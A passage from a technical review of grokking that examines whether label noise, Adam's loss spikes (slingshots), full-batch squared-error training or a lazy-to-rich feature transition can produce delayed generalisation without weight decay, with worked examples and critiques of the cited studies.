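where ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the network's output on example i with respect to the weights. This measures how much small changes in the weights alter the training outputs. Blanc and colleagues proved that a solution with zero training error attracts the weights only if it is a local minimum of this quantity within the zero-loss set. With the loss written as half the squared error, the quantity also equals the trace of the Hessian there. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace adds up the curvature in all directions.

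Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended this local result to the whole path of training. They proved that training with label noise comes close to a point where the slope of a modified loss is nearly zero. For small learning rates, this modified loss is

training loss + (ησ²/B) · ¼ · (trace of the Hessian),

where σ² is the variance of the label noise. The drift is therefore stronger with a higher learning rate and weaker with a larger minibatch. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, strengthens it further, tenfold at the common setting of 0.9.

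### An example with two weights

A model with two weights, u and v, and output uv illustrates this. If the target is 1 and the loss is ½(uv − 1)², every point on the curve uv = 1 fits perfectly, and the trace of the Hessian there is u² + v². The trace is about 16 at (4, 0.25) and 2 at (1, 1), the flattest point on the curve with positive weights.

Now add label noise by changing the target at random to 1 + δ or 1 − δ at each step. If r is the output minus the noisy target, gradient descent changes u by −ηrv and v by −ηru. Squaring the new weights and subtracting gives

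new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²r²) · old (u² − v²).

This holds exactly for any r. Near the curve, r² is about δ² on average, so the gap between u² and v² shrinks by a fraction of about η²δ² per step. With η = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, the gap halves roughly every 28,000 steps. Halving the learning rate quadruples this time. Meanwhile, the ordinary gradient keeps uv close to 1, so the weights move from (4, 0.25) towards (1, 1) and then fluctuate around that point.

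Weight decay of strength λ would shrink the same gap by a fraction of about 2ηλ per step, so label noise acts here like weight decay of strength ηδ²/2, or 0.00125 with these numbers. It moves the weights along the zero-loss set towards a smaller norm because the trace of the Hessian equals the squared norm in this example. Boursier and colleagues, and Musat (2025) in *The Geometry of Grokking*, analysed very weak weight decay, which also moves the weights this way.

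The example also shows that a flatter solution isn't necessarily better. The output is 1 at both (4, 0.25) and (1, 1), so moving between them doesn't change any predictions. The drift can help only if it changes the model's outputs on new data.

Li and colleagues proved that it does so in a linear model with many coefficients, each written as u² − v² with its own pair of weights. The smallest possible u² + v² for a coefficient c is |c|, so label noise ends up minimising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which is again the L1 penalty, at least for inputs of ±1. If the true rule has only k non-zero coefficients out of d, training with label noise recovers it from a number of examples proportional to k ln d.

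Gradient descent without label noise does much worse in this model if it starts from very large weights. Training is then lazy, meaning the model's features barely change. With 1,000 examples and 10,000 coefficients, the expected test loss is at least 90% of the loss of a model that always outputs zero. Gradient descent with label noise still reaches the true rule from almost any starting point, after a number of steps proportional to 1/η².

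### Delayed generalisation with label noise

Blanc and colleagues produced something very close to grokking without weight decay. Their task was to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements, each a random weighted sum of its entries. The model's estimate was a weight matrix multiplied by its own transpose. Training error quickly fell to zero whether or not they added noise to the labels. Test error levelled off at a high value without the noise, but with it fell to zero much later, after a delay inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate.

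The runs without label noise still used random samples of the data, so ordinary sampling noise was not enough to make the model generalise. Here too, label noise acted like weight decay. Blanc and colleagues calculate that their sharpness measure, averaged over random measurements, is proportional to the squared norm of the weights, which is the quantity weight decay penalises.

In another experiment, a small neural network fitted a curve to a few points. Without label noise, training settled on a curve about 5.2 units long. With label noise, the network again fitted the points early, then slowly changed to a smoother curve about 4.3 units long.

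Damian and colleagues tested a much larger network, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used no weight decay and started from weights that already classified all the training images correctly. One starting point had a test accuracy of 76%. The other had only 48%, because they had made the network memorise random labels before training it on the correct ones. They then continued training while replacing labels at random with a probability of 0.2. Test accuracy rose from 76% to the level reached by ordinary minibatch training from random weights, and from 48% to within one percentage point of that level. It rose as the trace of the Hessian fell, although this correlation can't show that flatness caused the improvement.

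Label noise is added deliberately, so these are cases of explicit regularisation. They show that noise can make a network generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Minibatch noise alone would have to have the same effect to explain Power and colleagues' division run.

### Whether minibatch noise lasts

Under squared error, minibatch noise disappears once the network fits every example. The gradient for one example is its error times the gradient of the output, so when all the errors are zero, every minibatch gradient is zero. Damian and colleagues point out that minibatch training therefore gets stuck at any poor solution that fits the data perfectly, but does not settle there when label noise is added.

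According to the formula for the two-weight model, the gap between u² and v² shrinks only while r differs from zero, and it shrinks little before the noise dies out. For example, starting near (4, 0.25) with an error of 1 and no label noise, gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01 removes the error within a few dozen steps, while the gap shrinks by only about 0.03%.

Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so its gradient noise never disappears, but the noise shrinks as the network becomes more confident. In the earlier example with 113 answers, raising the correct answer's logit from 10 to 20 reduces the gradient with respect to the logits about 22,000-fold, and the variance of the noise by a factor of nearly 500 million. If the drift is proportional to this variance, as it is for label noise, the drift would almost stop.

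Adam may prevent this, because its rescaling can keep the steps about the same size when all the gradients shrink together. The noise in the updates then persists until the gradients are about as small as a tiny constant that Adam includes in the rescaling. Minibatch noise might therefore have kept moving Power and colleagues' network long after plain gradient descent would have nearly stopped. But Li and colleagues leave extending their theory to Adam for future work, so their results do not guarantee that this movement leads to flatter solutions.

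Even in plain gradient descent, minibatch noise does not always push the weights toward flatter solutions. Damian and colleagues constructed an example in which it makes the weights cycle forever. The kind of solution the noise pushes toward changes along the cycle, so training does not gradually reduce any single quantity.

Gradient noise would persist if no network could fit the data exactly. Blanc and colleagues note that training with label noise is equivalent to ordinary minibatch training on a dataset with two copies of every example, one with its target slightly too high and the other slightly too low. A network can't fit both copies, so at least one always has an error. They suggest that a sufficiently large and complex dataset might have a similar effect. Modular arithmetic doesn't sustain the noise in this way, because each equation has exactly one right answer and the network can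 learn them all.

Noise may also have its main effect before the network settles. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) covers learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and minibatches of 10 to 500 examples. The networks moved between valleys of the loss early in training and later stayed in one. Stronger noise delayed this freezing and let them reach flatter solutions. The experiments were not about grokking, but they suggest that noise could help some networks by keeping them from settling in a poor valley. That would improve generalisation but would not explain why it comes late.

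### Attempts to make networks grok with noise

One researcher tested the random walk in informal experiments that tried to move networks among zero-loss solutions without weight decay. The networks had already fitted their training data but generalised badly. One method added random noise after each step, another rewarded distance from the starting weights, and a third rewarded a larger weight norm. All three raised test accuracy somewhat above that of Adam without weight decay, but the gains soon levelled off, and none produced the lasting improvement that weight decay does. Rewarding a larger norm gave the biggest improvement, up to 40%, but it was unstable and left the network worse than at the start.

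The researcher also tried Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that treats the weights as a particle rolling over the loss surface. It did not produce grokking at any setting tried, with or without weight decay, so the failure may have been due to the implementation or the limited computing budget.

These failures do not rule out a role for noise. Grokking is sensitive to training settings, and the three methods that helped did so only with little or no momentum. They helped most near the point where test accuracy was already rising. Dropout, another source of randomness, made Nanda and colleagues' networks grok, but unlike minibatch noise it does not fade when the network fits its data. It also penalises solutions that depend on any single neuron, so its success is not evidence for an undirected walk.

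Sager and colleagues added a push at right angles to the gradient during training. When the direction of the push changed at every step, their networks still grokked. When the push stayed the same for the whole run, the networks fitted the training data, but their test accuracy was still near zero after 15,000 epochs. Networks did grok when the fixed push faded as the training loss fell. Sager and colleagues explain these results through weight decay, which removes weight in directions that do not affect the training outputs unless a persistent push maintains it. Random pushes largely cancel out, so they don't stop weight decay from removing this weight. On this reading, noise is compatible with grokking but does not cause it.

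Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, varied the batch size, learning rate and strength of weight decay on modular arithmetic and permutation tasks, with ten runs per setting. Noise affected the weight norm at which the networks first fitted the training data, and this norm fell and then rose as the learning rate increased. But in their account, generalising solutions have a smaller norm than memorising ones, and weight decay helps training reach them. Both the theory and the experiments included weight decay, so neither shows whether noise would be enough without it.

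A more direct test would vary only the batch size, with weight decay off. If noise acts by drift or by a simple random walk, the delay in steps should be roughly proportional to B/η², so doubling the batch size would double it. If the network has to cross a barrier, the delay should grow exponentially with B/η. Ersoy and Wiesner changed only the learning rate, which also affects how far the network moves even without noise.

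Power and colleagues' comparison of training methods on permutations is still the closest thing to such a test. Minibatch noise helped, but some full-batch networks generalised without it.

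## Loss spikes in late training with Adam

When a network is trained with Adam, its training loss can stay near zero for a long time, then suddenly jump and fall again. This can happen many times in one run, even when every step uses all the data. *The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak et al., 2022) calls the cycle around each jump a slingshot. It reports that, without explicit regularisation, grokking happened "almost exclusively" when slingshots began. The journal version, *The Slingshot Effect* (Thilak et al., 2024), weakens this to "predominantly".

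Their main experiment closely followed Power and colleagues' division run, again with a two-layer transformer, a learning rate of 0.001 and no weight decay. Training accuracy was high by about step 300, but test accuracy began to rise only after step 100,000. They also recorded the norm of the last layer's weights, which turn the network's internal features into logits, and how much the features changed at each step. Power and colleagues had not reported either measurement.

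### The slingshot cycle

Once the network fits its training data, the last layer's weights start to grow quickly. This scales up the logits and lowers the cross-entropy, but rarely changes which answer has the highest logit. The features barely change during this phase, and the training loss stays low.

The growth of the last layer's norm ends abruptly. The network begins to get training examples wrong, the loss spikes, and the features change rapidly. The norm then levels off while the loss fluctuates. Later the loss settles, the norm starts growing again, and the cycle repeats. Test accuracy typically rises sharply near the time when the norm goes from growing to level.

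This could explain both the delay and the improvement. During the growth phase, the network lowers its loss without forming a generalising circuit. The spike forces changes in the earlier layers, where most of that circuit would have to form. Consistent with this, Thilak and colleagues found that the weights below the last layer ended up pointing further from their starting direction in runs with slingshots than in runs without.

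In one set of experiments, slingshots and generalisation both occurred on all 18 modular arithmetic datasets. Slingshots also appeared in image classifiers, and even in a network of six purely linear layers.

### How Adam can become unstable

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares. It then changes the weight by

−μ · m / (√v + ε),

where μ is the learning rate and ε is a small constant, 10⁻⁸ by default. If the gradient has a steady size g, the step has size μg/(g + ε). While g is much larger than ε, this is close to μ, however small the gradient is. Once g is far below ε, the step is about (μ/ε)g, so Adam behaves like plain gradient descent with a learning rate of μ/ε. In the division run that is 100,000.

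Thilak and colleagues worked out when such steps are stable for a quadratic loss, using only the current gradient in place of the two averages. With a single weight x and the loss ½ax², where a is the curvature, each step multiplies x by

1 − μa/(a|x| + ε).

Very close to the minimum, a|x| is negligible next to ε, and the factor is about 1 − μa/ε. The weight gets closer to the minimum only if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires a < 2ε/μ. For plain gradient descent, the factor is 1 − μa, and the condition is a < 2/μ. With many weights, a is the largest curvature in any direction. With the division run's settings, the limit on a is 0.00002 for the simplified Adam and 2,000 for gradient descent.

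On this basis, Thilak and colleagues conjectured that Adam with a small ε can settle only where the loss is extremely flat, because elsewhere it amplifies small gradients until the weights jump to a different region. On all four arithmetic tasks they plotted, the curvature of the loss along each update direction peaked when the last layer's norm stopped growing.

This is weak evidence about the cause. A spike would raise the curvature whatever caused it, because cross-entropy curves more when a network is less certain of its answers. The quadratic model also does not produce spikes by itself, since a weight that violates the condition jumps back and forth across the minimum and stays within about μ of it. Thilak and colleagues acknowledge that they have no satisfactory theory of slingshots.

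### Whether ε changes the spikes or the speed of learning

If slingshots depend on huge effective learning rates, a larger ε should prevent them. Thilak and colleagues tested this on the division task, changing only ε, and every run that grokked also had slingshots. With ε at 10⁻⁸, the network went through several slingshots and grokked. Larger values produced fewer slingshots and later grokking. At 10⁻⁵ there were no slingshots, and the network still showed no sign of generalising after 500,000 updates.

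The obvious reading is that the spikes caused the grokking. But ε also controls how fast the network learns between spikes. For a steady gradient, the formula gives these step sizes:

| Size of gradient | Step with ε = 10⁻⁸ | Step with ε = 10⁻⁵ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.00 μ | 0.99 μ | 1.01 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.00 μ | 0.50 μ | 2 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.91 μ | 0.0099 μ | 92 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.091 μ | 0.0001 μ | 909 |

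ε hardly matters early in training, when gradients are large. Once gradients shrink to 10⁻⁷, 500,000 steps with ε = 10⁻⁵ move the weights about as far as 5,400 steps with the default ε. The default run needed more than 100,000 steps to start generalising, so the run at 10⁻⁵ may have failed because it learned too slowly, with or without spikes. Slow learning would explain the smaller change in its lower layers equally well.

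The comparison between optimisers has the same problem. Thilak and colleagues saw slingshots with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, which all divide by the size of recent gradients. They saw none with minibatch gradient descent, with or without momentum, or with Adagrad, which divides by a total over all past gradients, including the large early ones. On modular division, gradient descent with momentum did not generalise in 1.5 million steps, three times as many as they ran with Adam. However, at the highest learning rate they tried, 0.1, a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷ would produce steps about 9,000 times smaller than Adam's.

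A better test would remove the spikes while leaving late learning fast. Thilak and colleagues came close by fixing the lengths of the last layer's weights and of the features entering it. The network could then lower its loss only by changing the directions of these vectors, not by scaling up its logits. With a suitable setting, the division network fitted its training data, generalised late and showed no instability. So a network can grok without slingshots if something else limits the norm. Thilak and colleagues think that stopping the weights from growing uncontrollably may be the most important factor.

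### Attempts to reproduce the spikes

*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reproduced slingshots with Adam and zero weight decay. On modular division, test accuracy jumped at each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 training steps. Spikes also occurred in all 20 runs of four kinds of image classifier (five seeds each), but not in a fifth kind, ResNet18. Most of the experiments used full batches, so slingshots do not require gradient noise. Noise tends to hide them, because some examples in a minibatch usually still have sizeable gradients, which keep Adam's denominator from becoming tiny.

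In their measurements, the typical update to a last-layer weight was about 0.00001 just before a slingshot's loss spike. At the spike, many of these weights moved by around 0.0004 in one direction or the other. These updates were about 40 times larger than the ones just before, but they were not especially large for Adam, since they were below the learning rate of 0.001. The network's predictions became almost random, and the loss returned to about the level of guessing.

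Liu and colleagues also confirmed the effect of ε. Raising it to 10⁻⁶ made spikes rarer, and raising it to 10⁻⁵ eliminated them. In another test, they switched from Adam to plain gradient descent late in training, with a learning rate of 100,000, which equals μ/ε at Adam's usual settings. The loss spiked at about the same time as it would have with Adam. Adam recovers from a spike because the large gradients increase v, which shrinks the next steps. Plain gradient descent doesn't shrink its steps this way, and the network never recovered. The spike therefore depends on the size of the steps and not on how Adam adapts them.

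These experiments are evidence against curvature as the trigger. Under the condition a < 2ε/μ, higher learning rates should be less stable, but Liu and colleagues found more slingshots at lower ones. Spikes also disappeared when they switched only the loss computation from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers, which reduces rounding error but hardly changes the curvature. They also argue theoretically that the curvature of cross-entropy vanishes as the network's predictions approach certainty, falling far below 2/μ. This argument is less convincing because the limit for Adam is much lower and also falls as the gradients shrink.

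Slingshots have been harder to find in shallow networks, including many of Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformers. But the same researchers could induce slingshots in a one-layer network by computing the loss at lower precision. This again suggests that precision matters and that depth is not necessary.

An informal study, *the slingshot helps with learning*, found slingshots in a network with one hidden layer trained on sparse parity, but only with weight decay. Each input is a string of 40 bits, and the answer depends on whether three particular bits, which the network has to discover, contain an odd number of ones. The slingshots appeared with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.01 and otherwise default settings, but not with Adam or with zero weight decay.

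The study's explanation shows why weight decay mattered there. It applies most clearly to hinge loss, which is exactly zero once every answer is right by a sufficient margin:

- With no gradient, m and v both shrink towards zero. By default, m loses 10% per step and v only 0.1%.
- Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights until the network no longer fits some training example well enough, and a gradient g suddenly returns.
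- If v has had time to vanish, the next step is μ · 0.1g/√(0.001g²), or about 3.2μ.
- If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the steps continue to grow, reaching about 6.5μ by the tenth.

This mechanism needs weight decay to move the weights back to where the gradient returns, so it cannot cause the spikes in the division run, which had no weight decay. Late training with Adam probably has more than one kind of instability that looks like a slingshot.

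### Whether the spikes help

The sparse parity study also tested whether slingshots improve generalisation. Across 100 runs with cross-entropy, the median log ratio of test loss after a slingshot to test loss before it was −0.438. If the logarithm is natural, test loss fell by about 35%. It fell by only 4% over intervals of the same length without a slingshot, and the difference was statistically significant.

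Slingshots may help simply because they move the weights a long way. When the study replaced them with jumps of the same size in random directions, test loss fell by a median of about 31%, which was not significantly different from the result with real slingshots. Resetting Adam's averages just before each slingshot made the spikes much smaller and left the network with a higher final test loss. This is more direct evidence that the spikes contributed, but it comes from one run, with weight decay on.

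Other networks have slingshots and never grok. Thilak and colleagues found such cases when they varied the task, the share of training data and ε. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) changed only which equations they used for training. They split the addition table modulo 97 in half so that a + b and b + a were always on the same side. Slingshots still occurred, but test accuracy stayed low across ten seeds. In an ordinary random split, about half of the held-out sums appear in reverse order in the training data, so learning that order does not matter helps a network a lot. In the symmetric split, learning this does not help with any held-out sum. A spike can disrupt the network's current solution, but the training data must also favour the general rule for the network to grok.

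Spikes can also sharply reduce test accuracy. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, trained a two-layer network without weight decay on a² + b² modulo 97. They compared the standard loss with a version that avoids a rounding error and produces no slingshots. Both networks reached 61% test accuracy by about step 1,250. A spike then cut the standard network's accuracy to 23%, while the other network's accuracy rose smoothly to 85%. On a³ + b, a spike cut accuracy from 60% to 21%.

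This experiment removed the spikes without changing ε, which the ε sweep could not do. It shows that test accuracy can keep rising late in training without weight decay or slingshots. These networks were already generalising fairly well after 1,250 steps, so the experiment doesn't show that a long delay before generalisation can also occur under these conditions.

Barron and colleagues suggest that the effect of a spike depends on what else controls the size of the weights. Thilak and colleagues' transformer used layer normalisation, which rescales the features of each example to a standard size before the last layer. Larger weights in the earlier layers then make each update smaller relative to the weights, without making the logits larger. Each spike increases the weight norm and so acts like an accidental cut in the learning rate. The network on a² + b² had no layer normalisation to stop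 larger weights from enlarging the logits. With weight decay, which already controls the norm, the spikes were only harmful, and average test accuracy on addition modulo 31 was 94% with spikes and 100% without them.

### Gradient variance as a gate

Acharya and Dhakal (2026), in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, give slingshots a different role. They keep v in the stability condition, which becomes

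curvature < (2/μ)(√v + ε).

They argue that the generalising solution is sharper than the memorising one because the waves in the rotation-based circuit have to line up precisely. With Adam, the network cannot settle there until v is large enough. A slingshot increases v, which shortens the steps and lets the network stay in the sharp region. This differs from Thilak and colleagues' account, in which slingshots push a network out of sharp regions.

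For addition modulo 41, Acharya and Dhakal found that the generalising solution was 721 times too sharp for the initial limit. But they calculated that limit from ε alone, as if v started at zero. Gradients are usually largest at the start of training and shrink as the network fits its data, so the limit should be high at first and then fall. Calling v a "variance" is also misleading here, because they trained on full batches and v therefore measures only the size of the gradients, with no sampling noise.

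Their runs used AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1, so they do not show that this gate could produce grokking without weight decay. They also found that an ε of around 0.0001 worked best on tasks of medium difficulty, ten times the value at which Thilak and colleagues' network failed to generalise. The learning rates differed, but weight decay may explain much of the difference in results. AdamW does not divide its decay by √v + ε, so a large ε shrinks the gradient steps without weakening the decay.

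Grokking with weight decay does not need slingshots. Varma and colleagues use this to argue against the slingshot explanation, since most of their networks grokked without any. However, Barron and colleagues note that both this team and Nanda and colleagues used 64-bit precision for the loss, which suppresses slingshots. The two teams' results therefore leave open whether slingshots matter when there is no weight decay. If Nanda and colleagues also used 64-bit precision in their run without weight decay, that may help explain why the network failed to grok.

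## Full-batch training with squared error

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) reports grokking in networks trained by plain full-batch gradient descent, with squared error as the loss and no explicit regularisation. This setup avoids both the gradient noise that comes from minibatches and the slingshots that come from Adam and similar optimisers. Training is deterministic once the starting weights and training set are fixed.

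Gromov's network has two layers and no attention. For addition modulo p, it has 2p inputs and p outputs, one output for each possible answer. Two of the inputs are 1, one for each number being added, and the rest are 0. Each hidden neuron adds its weights for the two active inputs and squares the sum. Each output is a weighted sum of these squares.

In the main run, the network trained on 49% of the table. Training accuracy reached 100% well before test accuracy suddenly rose. Training loss fell fairly steadily, while test loss climbed to a peak just before the jump. The weight matrices' norms started to grow at about the same time, so this network did not grok by shrinking its weights.

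### The solution that gradient descent finds

Gromov also wrote down weights that solve the task exactly in the limit of many hidden neurons. Each neuron uses a single frequency ω, a multiple of 2π/p. For the inputs a and b, its squared sum is

(cos(ωa + φ₁) + cos(ωb + φ₂))²,

where the phases φ₁ and φ₂ shift the two waves sideways. Multiplying this out produces the term 2 cos(ωa + φ₁) cos(ωb + φ₂), which equals

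cos(ω(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(ω(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂).

Squaring therefore turns separate waves in a and b into a wave in a + b. The neuron's weight to each possible answer c is cos(ωc + φ₃). If φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃, multiplying the wave in a + b by this weight gives ½cos(ω(a + b − c)) plus a term whose phases don't cancel.

The cosine without a leftover phase peaks when c is the right answer, whatever the frequency, so these contributions add up across neurons. The other terms have random phases and largely cancel. With N neurons, the useful sum grows in proportion to N and the sum of the other terms only as about √N, which is why wider networks are more accurate. This is essentially the rotation-based circuit that Nanda and colleagues found in transformers.

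Plain gradient descent came close to this solution. The weights became periodic, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the formula does, because trained phases can cancel better than random ones.

Gromov's main run and periodic solution for addition come from training without regularisation, but Gromov used AdamW to track how periodic the weights became over time and to find the solutions shown for a² + b², (a + b)² and ab. In the AdamW run, the weights grew more periodic from the start, and faster around the time of grokking. Regularisation and adaptive optimisers generally sped up grokking and made it possible with less data.

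*Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) points out that Gromov's formula shows which weights solve the task but not how training reaches them. Gromov suggests that, beyond a certain point, the network can lower its training loss further only by learning the right features. This does not explain why the network doesn't learn them at the beginning.

### From lazy to rich training

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose that the network first fits the training data using its initial features and only later changes those features. The early fit is fast but generalises badly if the initial features do not suit the task.

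In lazy training, the weights w stay so close to their starting values w₀ that the output for an input x is nearly linear in them:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) then works as a fixed list of features of x, and training only decides how much weight to give each one. The neural tangent kernel compares these lists for two inputs:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w, x) · ∇f(w, x′).

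The neural tangent kernel measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the network's output for x. In lazy training the kernel stays almost constant, while in rich training it changes as the network learns new features.

Kumar and colleagues control laziness by multiplying the network's output by a constant, called γ here. The larger γ is, the less the weights have to move to fit the targets. For example, a model with one weight w and output γ(w² − 1) could start at w = 1 and have a target of 1. With γ = 100, the weight only has to reach about 1.005, and the kernel, which is proportional to w², changes by 1%. With γ = 0.1, the weight has to reach about 3.3, and the kernel grows elevenfold. Kumar and colleagues also divide the learning rate by γ², so that the outputs initially change at the same speed for every γ.

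How badly the lazy fit generalises depends on how well the starting kernel suits the task. Kumar and colleagues measure this alignment as

yᵀKy / (‖K‖ · ‖y‖²),

where y is the list of targets, K the table of kernel values for all pairs of examples, and ‖K‖ the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The alignment is high if inputs that the kernel treats as similar also have similar targets.

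They expect grokking when training starts out lazy, alignment is low, and the dataset is of intermediate size. With too little data, the network never generalises, and with a lot of data, the training and test losses fall at the same time.

### The polynomial experiment

The main example is a regression task without modular arithmetic. Each input x consists of d random numbers, and the target is ½(β · x)², which depends only on the component of x along a fixed direction β. The network averages the outputs of many hidden neurons, each of which computes h + (q/2)h² from a weighted sum h of the inputs. It trains by plain gradient descent with no weight decay.

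The starting kernel strongly favours linear functions. In lazy training, the error in each function shrinks at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue under the kernel, which is 1/d for linear functions and 2q²/d² for most quadratic ones. With d = 100 and q = 1, the network therefore learns linear functions 50 times as fast. The true rule has no linear part, but on a small training set a linear function can match many of the targets by chance. As the network fits these chance matches, training loss falls and test loss rises.

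After one or two thousand epochs, the hidden weights begin to line up with β, the linear part shrinks, and test loss falls. Kumar and colleagues confirmed this order by splitting the test loss into contributions from the linear part, misalignment with β, and the overall scale of the weights.

Theory predicts which dataset sizes lead to grokking. The number of examples needed to learn the rule is proportional to d² for a model with fixed features and to d for a network that adapts its features. In one set of runs, the network failed to generalise with 50 examples, grokked with 120, and with 500 generalised without a delay.

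The delay varied continuously with γ. A large γ lengthened it and a small γ removed it. In the limit of infinite γ, where the features never change, the final results were poor. Multiplying the starting weights by a factor σ had a similar effect to multiplying γ by σ². This suggests another explanation for *Omnigrok*'s finding that large starting weights delay generalisation. They may do so by making training lazy, even if the generalising solution does not have a small norm.

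The weight norm rose while the network grokked, both here and in a modular addition run without weight decay. Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence against the circuit efficiency explanation. But that explanation is about which of two circuits needs a larger norm to produce equally large outputs, and a rise from the starting norm does not show this. The absence of weight decay is a bigger problem for the explanation.

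### How far the account extends

Kumar and colleagues also varied the alignment while holding γ fixed. They replaced the targets with eigenvectors of the starting kernel, numbered from fastest to slowest to learn with that kernel. The network generalised at once on the 1st, grokked on the 70th and never generalised on the 100th. This is good evidence that a mismatch between the starting features and the task causes the delay, at least in small networks of this kind.

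The evidence is less direct for transformers. Scaling the output of Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformer could lengthen or remove the delay. Raising weight decay from 1 to 5 also removed the delay, and raising γ from 0.5 to 1.4 then brought it back. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay helps end lazy training because it keeps changing the kernel. But all these runs had weight decay, and the transformer departed from its linear approximation early in training, long before it generalised. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a transition from lazy to rich training is sufficient for delayed generalisation but not necessary.

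Their modular addition run had no weight decay, but the delay between fitting the training data and generalising was short. A network with 100 hidden neurons trained on 90% of the addition table modulo 23. It got every training sum right after about 2,000 epochs and generalised after 3,000 to 4,000. Power and colleagues' division run, by contrast, took about a hundred times as long to begin generalising as to fit its training data. The addition run's test set had only 53 sums, and the network could have got around 86% of them right just by learning that order does not matter. Gromov's run, which held back half the table, is stronger evidence of grokking.

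There is also a theoretical reason to expect lazy training to generalise badly on modular addition. Mohamadi and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, proved that early in training, while the kernel is still roughly constant, a model must train on at least a fixed fraction of the addition table to get a low error on the whole table. This result applies to any model for which relabelling the numbers in the data only relabels the predictions. In their experiments, networks of Gromov's type left the lazy regime only after they had overfitted. But their proof that gradient descent can find a generalising solution relies on a tiny penalty on the largest weight, so it does not cover training without regularisation.

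Feature learning can produce the jump even without a neural network. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) used a kernel machine, which predicts from the similarity between inputs. After each fit, the method finds the input directions that most affect its predictions and changes the similarity measure accordingly. Over repeated rounds on modular arithmetic, test accuracy rose quickly from near zero to 100%. This supports the view that better features are enough for a sudden improvement. But the method changes its features by an explicit rule, so the result doesn't explain what would make gradient descent change them.

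### What drives learning after the early fit

Under squared error, a network that matches every target exactly has zero gradient and stops learning. The networks studied by Gromov and by Kumar and colleagues could keep learning because they had not matched the targets exactly early in training.

A network can reach 100% training accuracy while its squared error is still above zero, because it can pick the right answer without matching the targets exactly. If it gives 0.6 to the right answer, 0.3 to one wrong answer and 0 to the others, the squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. In Kumar and colleagues' modular addition run, the training loss was about 0.06 when training accuracy reached 100%. The loss then kept falling towards zero, and the network generalised while it fell.

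Grokking under these conditions requires the features to improve before the network has used its existing features to remove all the error. This explains why extreme laziness prevents generalisation instead of just delaying it. With infinite γ, the network reaches the best fit its starting features allow and stays there. Gromov also describes runs in which the training loss levelled off at a memorising solution and the test loss never came down from its peak.

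The size of the network probably affects whether it learns useful features before its training error reaches zero. Kumar and colleagues' modular addition network had about 6,900 weights, while its training set had nearly 11,000 target values (476 sums with 23 outputs each). A network of this size generally cannot memorise arbitrary answers exactly, so some error remains until it learns structure in the data. This error keeps changing the network's features.

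A much wider network gave the opposite result in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025). It had 2,048 hidden neurons and was trained on 2,016 sums modulo 71. It grokked with a weight decay of just 0.0002, but not without weight decay. When a network has more hidden neurons than training examples, the output layer alone can usually match every target, even if the hidden layer is still random.

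The theory in the same work is consistent with this interpretation. When weight decay is small, the useful part of the gradient at the hidden layer is proportional to the decay strength. Weight decay keeps the output layer from fitting the targets perfectly, and the small remaining error carries information about the task back to the hidden layer. Without weight decay, that error can vanish before the features have improved.

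The failure is less conclusive because the runs were short. *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (2026), which set out to replicate the experiment exactly, trained for 400 epochs with Adam. Longer training would help only if some error remained to drive it. Varying the width of Gromov's network relative to its training set, with weight decay off, could show whether this difference in size is what matters. The test would have to hold laziness constant, because changing the width can also change how fast features evolve. Gromov scaled the output layer so that even an infinitely wide network could learn features.

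This also resolves the apparent conflict with Boursier and colleagues' view that regression cannot grok without weight decay. Their theory concerns slow movement along the zero-loss set, but Gromov's network generalised before reaching that set. With squared error, grokking can therefore occur without weight decay only while the training loss is still falling, even if slowly.

### A delay in a linear model

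Delayed generalisation doesn't always involve new features. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) studies a linear "student" model that learns to copy a linear "teacher" model from random inputs. The student is trained by full-batch gradient descent on squared error, without weight decay in the basic case.

The delay arises because a finite training set covers some directions in the input space better than others. Let ν be the variance of the training inputs along one of their main directions. With learning rate η, the squared gap between the student's and the teacher's weights in that direction shrinks as e^(−4ηνt). The training loss multiplies this squared gap by ν, whereas the test loss multiplies it by one in every direction, because new inputs vary equally in all of them. If ν is small, the gap closes slowly and adds little to the training loss, but it adds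 its full squared size to the test loss.

The size of the effect depends on ρ, the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. If ρ is below 1, both losses eventually reach zero, and late in training the test loss is about

training loss / (1 − √ρ)².

For ρ = 0.9, that is about 380 times the training loss.

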